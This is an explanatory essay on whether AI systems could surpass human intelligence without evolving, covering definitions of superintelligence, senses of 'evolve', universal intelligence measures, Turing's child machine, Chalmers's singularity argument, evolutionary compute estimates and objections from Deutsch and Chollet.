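# Whether machines can surpass human cognitive abilities without evolving, and what evolving would mean for an AI system

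## What counts as surpassing humans, and five meanings of "evolve"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work which takes thought when people do it, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines already do some of this work better than anyone. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is much less clear whether a machine could surpass human thinking in general. People also disagree about whether building and training it well would be enough, or whether it would first have to evolve.

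Much of the disagreement is about what "surpass" and "evolve" mean. "Surpass" can mean anything from beating the world champion at one game to outdoing entire research fields at nearly everything. "Evolve" can mean anything from a car model's yearly redesign to natural selection. Two people might therefore agree on every fact about the machines, even if one thinks machines can't surpass us without evolving and the other thinks they already have.

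### How current systems get their abilities

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations. A network takes in numbers that represent a picture or a piece of text, then multiplies and adds them in many layers to produce numbers that represent an answer. The multipliers are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. People choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, but the weights are set by training. After the network produces an answer, a training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process on an enormous number of examples.

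A language model is a neural network that works on text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, which produces a base model. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages have over the past year started to match and overtake the first in their use of computing power.

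An AI model's weights usually stop changing at release, and the model is then called frozen. It can still work through a problem in writing before it answers, look things up, or run other programs. But it lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after release. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the missing components that researchers are now trying to add. They report, without citing a survey, a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods won't produce a system that matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks without such additions.

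### Better at what, and than whom

A system is superhuman in the narrow sense if it does better than the best people at one kind of task, as AlphaGo does at Go. A superintelligent system would do better than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks, and AlphaGo is nowhere near that.

The mention of groups changes the standard a lot. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains. That standard compares a machine with individuals. But it takes organisations to design airliners and run particle accelerators, so Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the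 technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to beat such groups reliably on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The year 2010 serves as a cut-off because human performance improves as people get better tools. Without a cut-off, people could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

The two standards are far apart. A system that matched a good specialist in every field but exceeded the specialists in none would fall between them. No single human has that range, and Genewein and colleagues grant that such a system would arguably count as a form of superintelligence, although it falls short of their own definition.

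Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds a further distinction, between the ways in which a mind can be better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, summarises three:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. It is strongest on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when somebody adds members or organises them better.
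- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, in the way that humans do things other animals can't.

Making a mind faster has different effects from adding more minds. In the post's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. From this the post infers that a fast single mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task or pass messages around. The post also gives a counterexample to this inference, which is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and this variety contributes to what they achieve.

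Most of the argument is about quality, since few people would deny that a computer can do a familiar thing faster. Bostrom thinks the difference matters less in the long run, because each of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. For example, a very fast mind of ordinary quality could use its extra time to design a better one. He may well be right, but the fast mind would then reach higher quality by making a successor, which many people would call evolving.

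### A scale with no mark at the human level

All of these definitions take people as the yardstick. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

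The symbols stand for the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and yields the next action, or probabilities for each possible action. A program counts as an agent, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a game, a puzzle, any set of rules that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
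- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some agreed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
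- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

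A machine can beat the best human chess player and still have a tiny $\Upsilon$, because the measure gives little credit for narrow skill. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is complex enough that it has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, since that program can exploit simple regularities in nearly any environment.

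It also makes intelligence a continuum. $\Upsilon$ gives each agent a single number that doesn't depend on other agents, unlike an IQ score, which places a person relative to other people. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. People score somewhere in between, and the formula has no term for them, so their score isn't a special point on the scale. Legg and Hutter don't know what that score is, but they suspect it may not be all that high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses.

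The measure faces serious objections. No program can calculate $K$ exactly, so none can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents ranks higher, and Legg and Hutter had no elegant solution to this problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, on which the justification for the weights depends. One can also doubt whether an average over all computable worlds matters much to people, who live in only one of them.

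Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the measure loosely, as a reason not to worry about exact thresholds. They add that a real system can do far better than people on one task and worse on another. Using the measure this loosely seems about right. It has no mark at the human level because of how Legg and Hutter defined it, and that definition can't settle whether anyone can build a machine that surpasses that level.

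### Five meanings of "evolve"

People use the word for at least five different processes, and "without evolving" makes a different claim under each.

1. People improve successive versions, as they have with bicycles. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, objects to calling this evolution at all: technologies don't evolve, "we make them evolve", and he would keep the word for machines that survive and build other machines without human help. If redesign by people does count, then "without evolving" means without predecessors. No machine will surpass anybody that way, and nobody claims otherwise.
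2. A system learns in training, like a music student who practises for years before a first concert. "Without evolving" would then mean that people wrote every rule of the system by hand. For a narrow task this can be enough. Legg and Hutter note that chess largely reduces to brute-force search, that is, to trying out huge numbers of moves.
3. A system goes on learning after release, like a doctor who gets better with every year of practice. The claim is now that a frozen model could surpass people with the weights it left training with. This version is in real dispute.
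4. Somebody makes variants, tests them and builds on the best, as a gardener does who saves seed only from the best tomato plants. The name for this in computing is evolutionary search, and it is the closest of the five to biology. Ordinary training works differently, since it makes calculated corrections to one network instead of picking winners among rivals. "Without evolving" says here that methods other than variation and selection are enough.
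5. A system changes the process that makes its successors. A workshop does this when it uses its lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. When AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same work better, the loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is its extreme form. To surpass people without evolving would mean, on this reading, that human researchers got there without AI help.

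The claim about unaided researchers is getting hard to test. Genewein and colleagues note that current AI systems already speed up AI research to some degree, for instance by making programming faster. AI will probably have helped build any future system that surpasses people, and the argument will be over how much that help mattered.

A system can also have evolved in some of these senses but not in others. A released language model is the product of redesign and training, but if its weights are frozen, it does no continual learning. Whether such a model gained its abilities "without evolving" therefore depends on which sense is meant.

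Genewein and colleagues classify self-improvement differently, by what carries the improvement from one generation to the next, and they take the names of their categories from human history.

Genetic self-improvement works through changes to code and design, such as better architectures, training methods and chips. The human counterpart is DNA, which changes slowly. AI systems could get quick and detailed access to their own code, so this route might matter far more for them than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

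Memetic evolution works through accumulated data and knowledge, as human culture does. Any proof, software tool or set of notes that saves effort later contributes to it. Developers can train the next model on these, or the present model can look them up. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is their example of what this can do while the design stays fixed. Each generation of the program learned from data that the previous one had produced.

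Cooperative self-improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the savings support a larger group with room for more specialists. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt, even with every relevant book at hand. They are unsure how much this matters for AI. Today's groups of AI systems mostly consist of generalists with different instructions, and gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

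These three types don't line up neatly with the five meanings. Suppose a frozen model keeps a growing library of its own notes and consults it before each task. Its weights never change, yet the model and library together do better every month. Some people call this continual learning in a wide sense, while others would say the model has learned nothing. Similarly, a group of frozen models might improve by organising itself better, even though none of its members improves. In cases like these, whether a system has evolved can depend on where one draws its boundary.

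### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

The dispute began before electronic computers existed. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace wrote that nobody should expect original ideas from the Engine, which could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform." If that holds for machines in general, then whatever a machine achieves was already contained in its orders, and it seems impossible, or at least very strange, for a machine to surpass the people who instruct it.

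The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the objection twice, first answering it piece by piece. He argued that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about, and that her evidence gave her no reason to expect more. To the complaint that a machine never does anything really new, he replied that no one can be sure their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they were taught. To the complaint that machines never surprise us, he replied that they surprised him all the time. He thought this complaint rested on the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If it doesn't, then merely working out consequences can produce something that the person who gave the orders did not know.

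Turing's second reply was a plan to program a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it. He guessed that a program able to pass for a human in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need about fifty years to write that much, provided they threw nothing away, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable." He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short.

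Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky accident.

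He proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. This is reinforcement learning in outline. He also saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives very little information, no more than the number of rewards and punishments. So he wanted a language for giving instructions as well. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

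The plan provides an answer to Lovelace that the earlier replies don't. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, so the teacher hasn't ordered it to do each thing it does, and couldn't have. Turing asked how such a machine's rules can change if fixed rules describe how it reacts to any history whatever. His solution was that the basic rules stay the same, and learning changes only lesser rules that the machine holds for a time. Likewise, the agent $\pi$ in Legg and Hutter's formula is one unchanging rule, but it can behave differently after a thousand rounds than after ten.

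Turing said that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind, and that only the experiment would settle the matter. Part of Lovelace's point also survives his plan, because people still write the first program, choose the lessons, hand out the rewards and decide which child machine is better. The last job is that of an evaluator, the test or judge that decides which outputs or variants count as better. Turing thought machines would soon help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure, which comes close to recursive self-improvement. But he left open who would judge the results.

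When a machine outdoes people at something, we can ask three questions. The first is what produced the ability, which could be a rule somebody wrote, training, selection among variants, or some mixture. The second is how the machine exceeds people, whether at one task or many, against an individual or an organised group, in speed or in quality. The third is what people still had to supply. With a pocket calculator, engineers wrote the method into the circuits, the device is faster and more reliable than anyone at arithmetic but useless at everything else, and people supply every problem and every reason for wanting the answer.

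## Human intelligence as a product of evolution

The human brain is the only general intelligence that certainly exists, and natural selection produced it without a designer. Inherited traits that helped animals leave more offspring became more common, and over hundreds of millions of years this turned very simple nervous systems into brains that can do physics. People draw opposite conclusions from this history. Some infer that general intelligence has to evolve, since the only known example did. Others infer that it can't be very hard to make, since a process without foresight made it.

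### From evolution to design

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the optimistic inference part of a larger argument. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His yardstick is always an individual, so AI+ is a lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set with their research field of experts. The argument has three premises:

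1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a ban on the research could stop them.

Chalmers uses evolution to support the premise that there will be AI. He reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do this, people can too. Engineers should do it much faster, because they have a plan and intelligence to start from, which natural selection lacked. Turing also thought so when he planned his child machine.

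Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both steps of the argument to address the objection that evolution may have had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. This makes the move from evolution to engineering more plausible, but anyone who suspects a miracle or extreme luck will now deny that evolution produced intelligence in the required sense.

The argument establishes that a physical system can have general intelligence, at least for anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system. It is much weaker evidence of how hard such a system is to build. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a comparison with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the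 physicist Stephen Hsu offers a less optimistic comparison, with islanders surrounded by debris from the Second World War who conclude that they could make aluminium propellers themselves. Both comparisons seem fair to me within limits, since a working example can greatly encourage people and still give them little idea of how to make one.

People built aeroplanes without breeding better birds. Similarly, even if the brain proves that intelligence is possible, a machine may not have to acquire it the way the brain did.

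### Methods that can and cannot be extended

Chalmers relies on an extendible method to get from human-level AI to AI+, which exceeds human level. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. It is true almost by definition that if such a method produces AI, people will soon extend it to produce AI+. But Chalmers needs to defend the claim that the first method to reach human level will be extendible, or will at least lead quickly to one that is.

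Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence. The standard method is to have a baby, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Another method is brain emulation, which means simulating a brain on a computer neuron by neuron. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain, not more intelligent. Emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run emulations on faster hardware, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works.

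Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because programmers can improve nearly any program and can refine a learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. He therefore treats artificial evolution as one option among several and doesn't divide methods into evolved and designed ones.

Machine learning may not belong on that list as clearly as he suggests. A program that learns only to copy experts resembles an emulation, because even perfect copying would only bring it to the experts' level, but a program that learns from whether it wins or loses has no such limit. Whether a learning method can surpass people therefore depends on what it learns from as well as on how good the algorithm is.

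The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on recursive self-improvement, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. For Chalmers, the crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, all the generations together would add only about 21%, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

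### What evolution left unimproved

There are several reasons to doubt that the human brain is already about as good as a brain can be, so machines may have room to surpass it. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, points out that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead, and being first doesn't suggest that a design is close to the best possible.

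The brain is also subject to physical limits that a computer isn't. Its size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a digital computer than in a brain, so in principle a computer with a million times the brain's computing power could do the brain's calculation in a millionth of the time.

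Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals survive and reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom note that a cleverer animal may need more energy or take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. If most animals of a species die young, an improved ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much of the selection in our past had nothing to do with thinking, such as the selection for immune systems that could resist evolving parasites. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, although a larger change would.

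Hsu's Nautilus essay gives a more direct argument that human intelligence has room to increase. Thousands of places in the genome each slightly influence cognitive ability. He calculates very roughly that a person with the better variant at all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of over 1,000. This extrapolation assumes that thousands of small effects would keep adding up far outside the measured range, and it isn't clear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, since IQ measures people relative to one another. But even a small fraction of that improvement would make a person more intelligent than any human so far.

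The physical limits on the human brain are better evidence about speed and size than about quality of thought. Elephants have larger brains than humans, so size alone is not enough for greater intelligence. Still, the limits show that there is no good reason to expect human ability to be the best possible.

### A planet where intelligence happened

Shulman and Bostrom raise an objection that applies even if every step of human evolution was entirely natural. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or takes such luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$, everyone who is around to ask the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. We therefore seem to learn nothing about how hard it was from the fact that it evolved here. If it was extremely hard, that fact gives engineers little reason to expect that they can reproduce it.

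This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence had to pass a filter before anyone could see it. Philosophers have not settled how to correct for it, and the two leading proposals give very different answers.

Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers of their kind who exist. In the paper's illustration, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101. The same reasoning doesn't shift the probability that intelligence evolves easily rather than rarely, because in both cases every observer comes from a planet where it evolved.

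The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even. Applied to evolution, the assumption favours, by a factor of around $10^{1000}$, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, since that many more planets would contain observers like us. That would rescue Chalmers's argument. But the assumption also requires us to be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance at all that it does. Consequences like this are hard to accept, so I would not want the case for AI to depend on the assumption.

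Under self-sampling, the details of how life developed still provide useful evidence. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other lineages did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. So did crows and elephants, to varying degrees, in lineages that separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Without earlier training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. It is therefore unlikely that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system requires an extremely improbable event.

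Shulman and Bostrom note limits to this argument. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once, so the unlikely step could have come before their lineages split. An octopus brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale up to human ability, much as scaling up a chess program doesn't produce a scientist. No second species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented others from doing so.

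The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Suppose that intelligence required a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If $n$ such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. So among the planets that succeed within their habitable period $t_0$, the share that succeed by an earlier time $t_e$ is

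$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n$$

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which would probably have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required seven hard steps, meaning very unlikely evolutionary changes, it would appear at least this early on about 21% of the planets where it evolved. With twenty hard steps the share is about 1%, and with a hundred it is below one in a billion. Earth's timing is therefore evidence against a long series of lucky accidents. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

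But it can't rule out a few extremely hard steps. Among planets where a step happened in time, one that would normally take a trillion years looks much like one that would normally take ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. That seems right, especially if the hard steps came before nervous systems, as the origin of life did, because computer engineers don't have to repeat those steps.

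### The cost of repeating evolution

Suppose that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. One could then, in principle, run the whole process again on a computer. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much calculation that would take, as part of a forecast of when AI would have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her three inputs:

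- Neurons have existed for about a billion years, which she rounds to $10^{16}$ seconds.
- About $10^{21}$ animals with neurons were alive at any given time.
- The average one did about as much calculation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at $10^4$ operations per second.

Multiplying these figures gives $10^{41}$ operations. The largest AI training run of 2025 used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$, so matching evolution would take about 200 trillion such runs. Shulman and Bostrom report that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, hardware improvement alone would take about 96 years to close the gap.

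The estimate could be far too high or far too low. It counts only activity inside nervous systems and leaves out the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt list one proposal to simulate the whole Earth at the molecular level, which would take $10^{60}$ operations. They also list an adjustment of up to a factor of a million for the selection effect, since a fair estimate might have to include planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. Their own estimate takes the energy Earth has received from the Sun and assumes that all of it powered computation as efficient as a human body's. This gives an upper bound of about $2 \times 10^{40}$, close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because most of that energy never reached a nervous system.

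If machines had to repeat evolution to surpass us, it would probably take a very long time. But Cotra used her figure as a soft upper bound because she assumed that human-designed methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast, which also included five estimates that require less computation.

There are good reasons to expect that engineers could greatly reduce the computation required. They can plug a computer into the mains, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They can test for reasoning directly, instead of waiting to see which animal has more offspring, and can arrange the tests from easy to hard. Shulman and Bostrom think such measures might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and say they have no good basis for choosing among these. A reduction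 of 15 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure within reach of the training runs of 2025, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far beyond them. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument for running evolution on a computer succeeds.

Engineers could instead find a quite different method. According to the evolutionary argument, if intelligence was not too hard for evolution to produce, it won't be too hard for engineers. The weakness of this argument is that it presupposes some confidence in engineers, which has to come from the record of AI research and not from estimates of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom remark that with enough of that confidence, one wouldn't need the argument about evolution at all.

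AI has since progressed faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her report, credits her with foreseeing the current boom but finds that her central forecast, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Most dates now under discussion fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. These are still forecasts, but the earlier dates would make no sense if developers first had to use as much computation as evolution did.

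### Whether training resembles evolution

Even if developers don't rerun natural selection, training may do something similar, in which case a trained system would have evolved. Gardels reports in *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think* that the philosopher Jacob Browning sees a close resemblance and describes both as "mindless learning", in which trial and error solves problems that nobody has thought through. Browning also thinks machines have an advantage because they needn't retrace the steps of evolution, which can build only on solutions it has already found.

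Another possibility, also included in Cotra's forecast, is that training corresponds to a single lifetime. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, she treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can "train" a general intelligence, but found no single obvious way to define that amount. It might be everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, or the far smaller amount one brain computes while growing up. AISafety.info reports that most estimates put the brain's calculating rate well below that of a current data centre. If so, a data centre could complete a childhood's worth of calculation in less time than a child needs.

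The lifetime comparison overlooks that evolution has already shaped the structure of a baby's brain and the way it learns. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that the true counterpart of evolution would be an automatic search for learning algorithms. Because human programmers mostly write those algorithms themselves, he compares their design work to evolution and training to learning within a lifetime. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, stresses that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas a network's weights retain what it learned in training. He concludes that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI will develop.

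Training doesn't resemble a lifetime of learning very closely either. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes how a network that learns one task and then trains on another gets much worse at the first, because the corrections for the new task overwrite the weights that the old one needed. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, so lack of capacity isn't the cause. People don't usually forget how to cook when they learn to drive. Developers can counter the forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but Erden objects that this takes more and more resources as experience accumulates.

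Erden argues that machine learning resembles the Modern Synthesis, the standard theory of evolution for much of the twentieth century, more closely than it resembles evolution itself. The theory explains adaptation mainly through the gradual accumulation of small inherited changes, and machine learning likewise makes small adjustments to a huge number of weights. Biologists have since paid more attention to how embryos develop, and Erden wants AI to borrow from that work by using systems made of distinct parts that can change without damaging the rest. This proposal for better AI is not evidence that present methods must stop at human level. Models also retain old knowledge well enough when developers train them on everything at once, as they do with most large models.

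In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that both comparisons mislead, and that developers are making ghosts rather than animals. An animal's mind comes from evolution and a life in a body, while a language model starts by imitating text that people have left behind. The metaphor is vague, but it does identify a difference between the two processes, since natural selection had no such text to draw on.

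### What people inherit from one another

Accumulated culture complicates the claim that human intelligence evolved. A child born today has much the same kind of brain as one born before farming, but can grow up to design a microchip because earlier people invented and passed on writing, schools, number systems, tools and much else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that much of human ability comes from this inheritance, and less from individual brainpower than we tend to think.

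Other animals pass on a little of what they learn, such as the ways of using tools that Shulman and Bostrom mention in wild crows. Each human generation, though, can add to what it learns from the last, until nobody could work out more than a small part of the accumulated knowledge alone. Browning, in Gardels's account, says this reduces the need for trial and error because people can tell one another which solutions failed and teach the ones that worked.

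If Henrich is right, evolution supplied the ability to learn from others, and much of the rest of human intelligence came later and far more quickly. Cotra's $10^{41}$ operations would then be the computation needed to produce a brain that can take part in a culture, not the culture itself. A machine can receive much of that culture directly as text, without a body or ancestors, so it may be able to skip much of what evolution had to do.

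An AI system does not get everything from the written record. People learned which plants were poisonous when someone ate them and fell ill, and which bridge designs were sound after others collapsed. The record contains many of these results, but adding to it still requires a way to test whether a new idea works.

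## Arguments that human thought is an upper limit

Even if intelligence doesn't have to evolve, people might already have about as much of it as any mind can. Several scientists and philosophers have argued for something like this. Others make the much weaker claim that intelligence must have some limit. Nothing can travel faster than light, but sprinters are nowhere near that speed. An argument that machines can't surpass people also needs a reason to think that people are near the limit of intelligence.

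### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks machines could one day match human thought but not go fundamentally beyond it. He explains why in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 podcast interview.

Deutsch begins with hardware. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple kind of machine can carry out any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch takes the brain to be a universal machine of this kind. With enough patience and paper, a person could work through any program by hand. So a brain's hardware limits only its speed and memory, and Deutsch expects people to overcome both limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

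Some ideas might still be beyond us at any speed of thought. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if understanding them required a special piece of brain, that piece would only receive signals and send out others, so an artificial device could do the same and people could add it to their brains. He concludes that humans and intelligent machines can understand the same range of ideas, which makes people "universal explainers".

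*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a good objection. No real person or machine has unlimited memory, so a theory can be too large for a particular mind to hold, and a mind can't understand a theory it can't hold. A difference in the amount of memory can therefore become a difference in the kinds of theories a mind can understand.

Patel objects that people already seem to differ in what they can explain. Over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and it's hard to imagine them inventing quantum computing. Deutsch attributes these differences to culture and interest, except in cases of brain damage. He gives the example of a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he doesn't want to enough to learn it. Patel points out that identical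 twins who grow up apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answers that some unknown feature of how adults treat them might explain this. That could be true, but he doesn't identify the feature, so his reply defends the theory without giving evidence for it.

Even if Deutsch is right that machines can surpass people in "only speed and memory", those advantages could matter a great deal. Suppose a program thinks exactly as a good researcher does but 50 times faster, so that it does ten years of thinking in about 73 days. If somebody ran 4,000 copies of it for a year, together they would do 200,000 researcher-years of thinking, as much as 20,000 experts do in a decade. At least for problems that need only thought and that the copies can divide up well, that roughly meets the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, even if no copy has an idea that people couldn't understand.

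Deutsch would say that people could speed themselves up too. But nobody knows how to run a human brain on faster hardware, and the machines would keep their lead until somebody does. People who caught up this way would also be thinking above the ordinary human level, so that level would not have been the limit.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. The essay argues that a mind's intelligence depends on its body, upbringing, culture and the problems it faces, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. Chollet wrote that you can't get more out of a factory line just by speeding up the conveyor belt. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published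 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Chollet appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist, and that a human mind specialises in being human just as an octopus's mind does in being an octopus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says citing it to establish limits on AI is "not a promising sign".

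Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain what is wrong with the inference. One simple way to predict a coin that may be biased is Laplace's rule. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

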